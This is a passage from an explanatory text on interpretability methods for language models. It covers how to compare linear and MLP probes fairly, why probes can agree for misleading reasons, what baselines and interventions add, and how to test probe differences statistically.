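The linear probe's score still supports the claim that the property is linearly readable. But the comparison with the MLP can no longer show that a non-linear probe would find nothing more in the activations, since a better-trained MLP might. An MLP that does well on training examples but badly on validation examples needs fewer hidden units, more weight decay or more data. One that does badly on both may need a different learning rate or more steps.

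Gurnee and Tegmark's results include several such cases. On headlines with Llama-2-7B, the MLP probe had an R² of 0.467 and the linear probe 0.564, although the MLP's 256 hidden units are more than enough to copy the linear probe. The MLP could clearly have done better, so its score is weak evidence about whether the model also holds non-linear information about dates.

Poor tuning can also distort a baseline. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examined how well CLIP, a model that links images and text, represents spatial relations. The study scored probes by how much of the spatial relation they recovered from CLIP's activations and from simple word counts, first with logistic regression and then with an MLP.

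| Input | Logistic regression | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Best early layer for the MLP | – | 0.214 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

When the MLP is used for both inputs, the best early layer seems to hold about as much spatial information as the word counts do. But logistic regression scored much higher than the MLP on the word counts, and no layer came close to that score of 0.359 with either probe. Using the best probe for each input gives a fairer comparison. The study's main conclusion, that the last layer has lost most of the spatial relation, holds with both probes.

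### Why agreement is not proof

Two probes can agree because they both rely on the same misleading clue. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, looked at one such clue in studies of grammar. The "linear context" in their title means the words just before and after a given word. They trained small MLP probes to predict those neighbouring words from that word's activations alone.

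On BERT, the probes identified the next word with up to 62.3% accuracy and the previous word with up to 51.2%, out of a vocabulary of 8,282 words. For words three places away, accuracy reached 14.7%. Before BERT's first layer, accuracy on neighbouring words was only 6% to 12%.

A probe that receives one word's activations has access to much of the surrounding phrase. If one direction in the activations records that the previous word was "the", a linear probe can give it a positive weight when predicting nouns. An MLP probe can do the same, and both will score well even if the network has no representation of nouns as such. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this explanation the context-only hypothesis, and argue that researchers who claim to find grammar in a network should be able to reject it.

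Gurnee and Tegmark raise a similar possibility about their maps. Suppose a model stores only which country each place is in. A linear probe for latitude could then give each country a weight equal to its latitude and put every city at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned the geography from its training labels, and an MLP probe could do the same.

Leaving whole countries out of a probe's training tests whether it relies only on country membership. The error for a place is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is, so random guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error on world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when their country was left out. That is still far better than chance, so country membership can't be the whole explanation. The error on New York places rose from 0.262 to 0.433 when their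 borough was left out, which is close to chance. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference (0.115 and 0.119).

The probes placed unseen countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because it might store other groupings that cross national borders.

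A probe can also score well because the labels are faulty. Jia and Mu first labelled the model's behaviour with keyword rules, and their three-way probe reached 99.9%. The rules' mistakes varied with the kind of change made to a step, so the probe could score well by recognising the kind of change. When a language model labelled the behaviour instead, the same probe architecture reached 75.0% on the same activations. The kind of change is visible in the text, so a linear probe would probably have scored very high on the old labels too, and the usual check would not have revealed the problem.

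The new labels also had errors. On 198 examples labelled by a person, the bypass probe was right 66.7% of the time, while always answering "bypass" would have scored 60.6%. This 6.1-point lead is about half the 12-point lead the probe had on the judge's labels, and with so few examples it could easily be chance.

### What other checks add

Control tasks can't rule out the context-only hypothesis. Neighbouring words don't help a probe predict random labels, but they can help it a great deal with real ones. Selectivity may therefore be high even when the probe uses only neighbouring words.

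Probing an untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the input and the architecture. In the Othello study, this check ruled out the possibility that the MLP probe could recover the board from any network that received the moves. But a gap in scores between the trained and untrained networks doesn't identify what training added. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a trained language model may simply keep a better record of nearby words.

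Restricting the probe further is not a reliable test either. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared BERT's sixth layer with its initial word vectors on two tasks about grammatical relations. If the sixth layer held those relations in an easily readable form, its advantage should have grown as the probes became smaller or were trained on less data. Instead, the two scored almost the same with the fewest hidden units, and the initial vectors did better with up to 1,024 training examples on one task and up to 512 on the other.

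A further test with ELMo suggests that training speed partly explains this. ELMo's initial word vectors are shorter than its first-layer vectors and did worse at every training size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each word vector to a copy of itself, the doubled vectors beat the first layer with up to 2,048 training examples. The copy adds no information, but it gives the probe two weights to adjust for every activation, which roughly doubles the effect of each training step. With all the data, the word vectors reached 72.9% with the copies and 72.7% without them, while the first layer reached 85.7%.

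A baseline that uses only the text deals more directly with clues that both probes share. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing a probe's R² between a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

*U* = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe has an R² of 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9. If simple inputs alone reach 0.5, the probe has recovered a quarter of the gap between that floor and the ceiling, but if they reach 0.1, it has recovered 63%. Garg applied floors based on the input text to well-known claims that language models represent geography, Othello boards, truth and the demographics of their users. Some claims held, while the text itself largely explained others. The result depends on which inputs the researcher counts as simple, and underestimating the ceiling makes *U* too high.

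Garg also shows why a falling score may be weak evidence about the network. In a test with simulated data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of input. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new inputs contained less information, while *U* rose slightly from 0.78 to 0.82.

None of these baselines shows whether the network uses the information. Testing that requires intervening on the activations. Jia and Mu took the direction that a linear probe used to detect error-following and added it to the activations while Gemma-2-9B continued its reasoning. None of 726 continuations from bypass examples turned into an error, and random directions worked no better or worse. With eight directions at the strongest setting, behaviour changed in 14 of 57 error-following examples.

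A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have made too small a change or made it in the wrong place. Othello-GPT's predictions changed only when Nanda and colleagues intervened on enough layers. Jia and Mu found that simple additions along these directions rarely control the behaviour, but the network may still use the information in another way.

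### Running a fair comparison

A comparison between a linear probe and a more flexible one is informative only if both had a fair chance. The researcher should:

1. Use the same activations, labels and data splits for both probes, and keep related examples, such as several steps from one maths problem, in the same split.
2. Give both the same number of configurations, the same class weights and the same selection measure, with ranges of settings that suit each architecture.
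3. Run the linear probe to convergence, and widen either grid if its best setting lies at the edge.
4. Pick the best configuration of each architecture on the validation set, and score both once on the same test set.
5. Report the validation scores of the full grid as well as the two winners.
6. Compare the two sets of test predictions with a paired test and give a confidence interval for the difference.

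The full grid lets readers see whether one architecture is ahead in most configurations or owes its lead to a single one.

McNemar's test is a suitable paired test for accuracy, since it uses only the examples on which exactly one probe is right. Suppose an MLP probe and a linear probe disagree on 60 of 1,000 test examples. The MLP is right on 40 of these and the linear probe on 20, so the MLP's accuracy is (40 − 20) / 1,000, or two points, higher. If the probes were equally good, each would be right on about 30. The test statistic is

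χ² = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. An exact calculation, based on the chance of getting a split at least this uneven from 60 coin tosses, also gives about 0.01.

If two probes score 86% and 84% on the same 1,000 examples, treating the results as coming from two separate sets gives a higher p-value than a paired test, about 0.21, because it ignores that an easy or hard sample tends to shift both scores together.

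The test assumes that the examples are independent. If each maths problem supplies several of them, the researcher should resample whole problems instead.

A difference between probes can have a small p-value without changing the study's conclusion. With 100,000 test examples and 6,000 disagreements split 3,100 to 2,900, the p-value is again about 0.01, but the difference is only 0.2 points. Even with the two-point difference, a claim of linear readability still holds if the linear probe scores 84% and the baseline is 50%. For a detector, the same two points mean 20 fewer errors per 1,000 inputs, which may well justify using the MLP.

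It therefore helps to decide before the test how large a gap would change the conclusion. In the example with 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. If only a gap of five points or more would matter, the conclusion stands even though the difference is statistically significant. If a gap of one point would matter, the researcher needs more test examples, because the interval includes gaps both smaller and larger than that.
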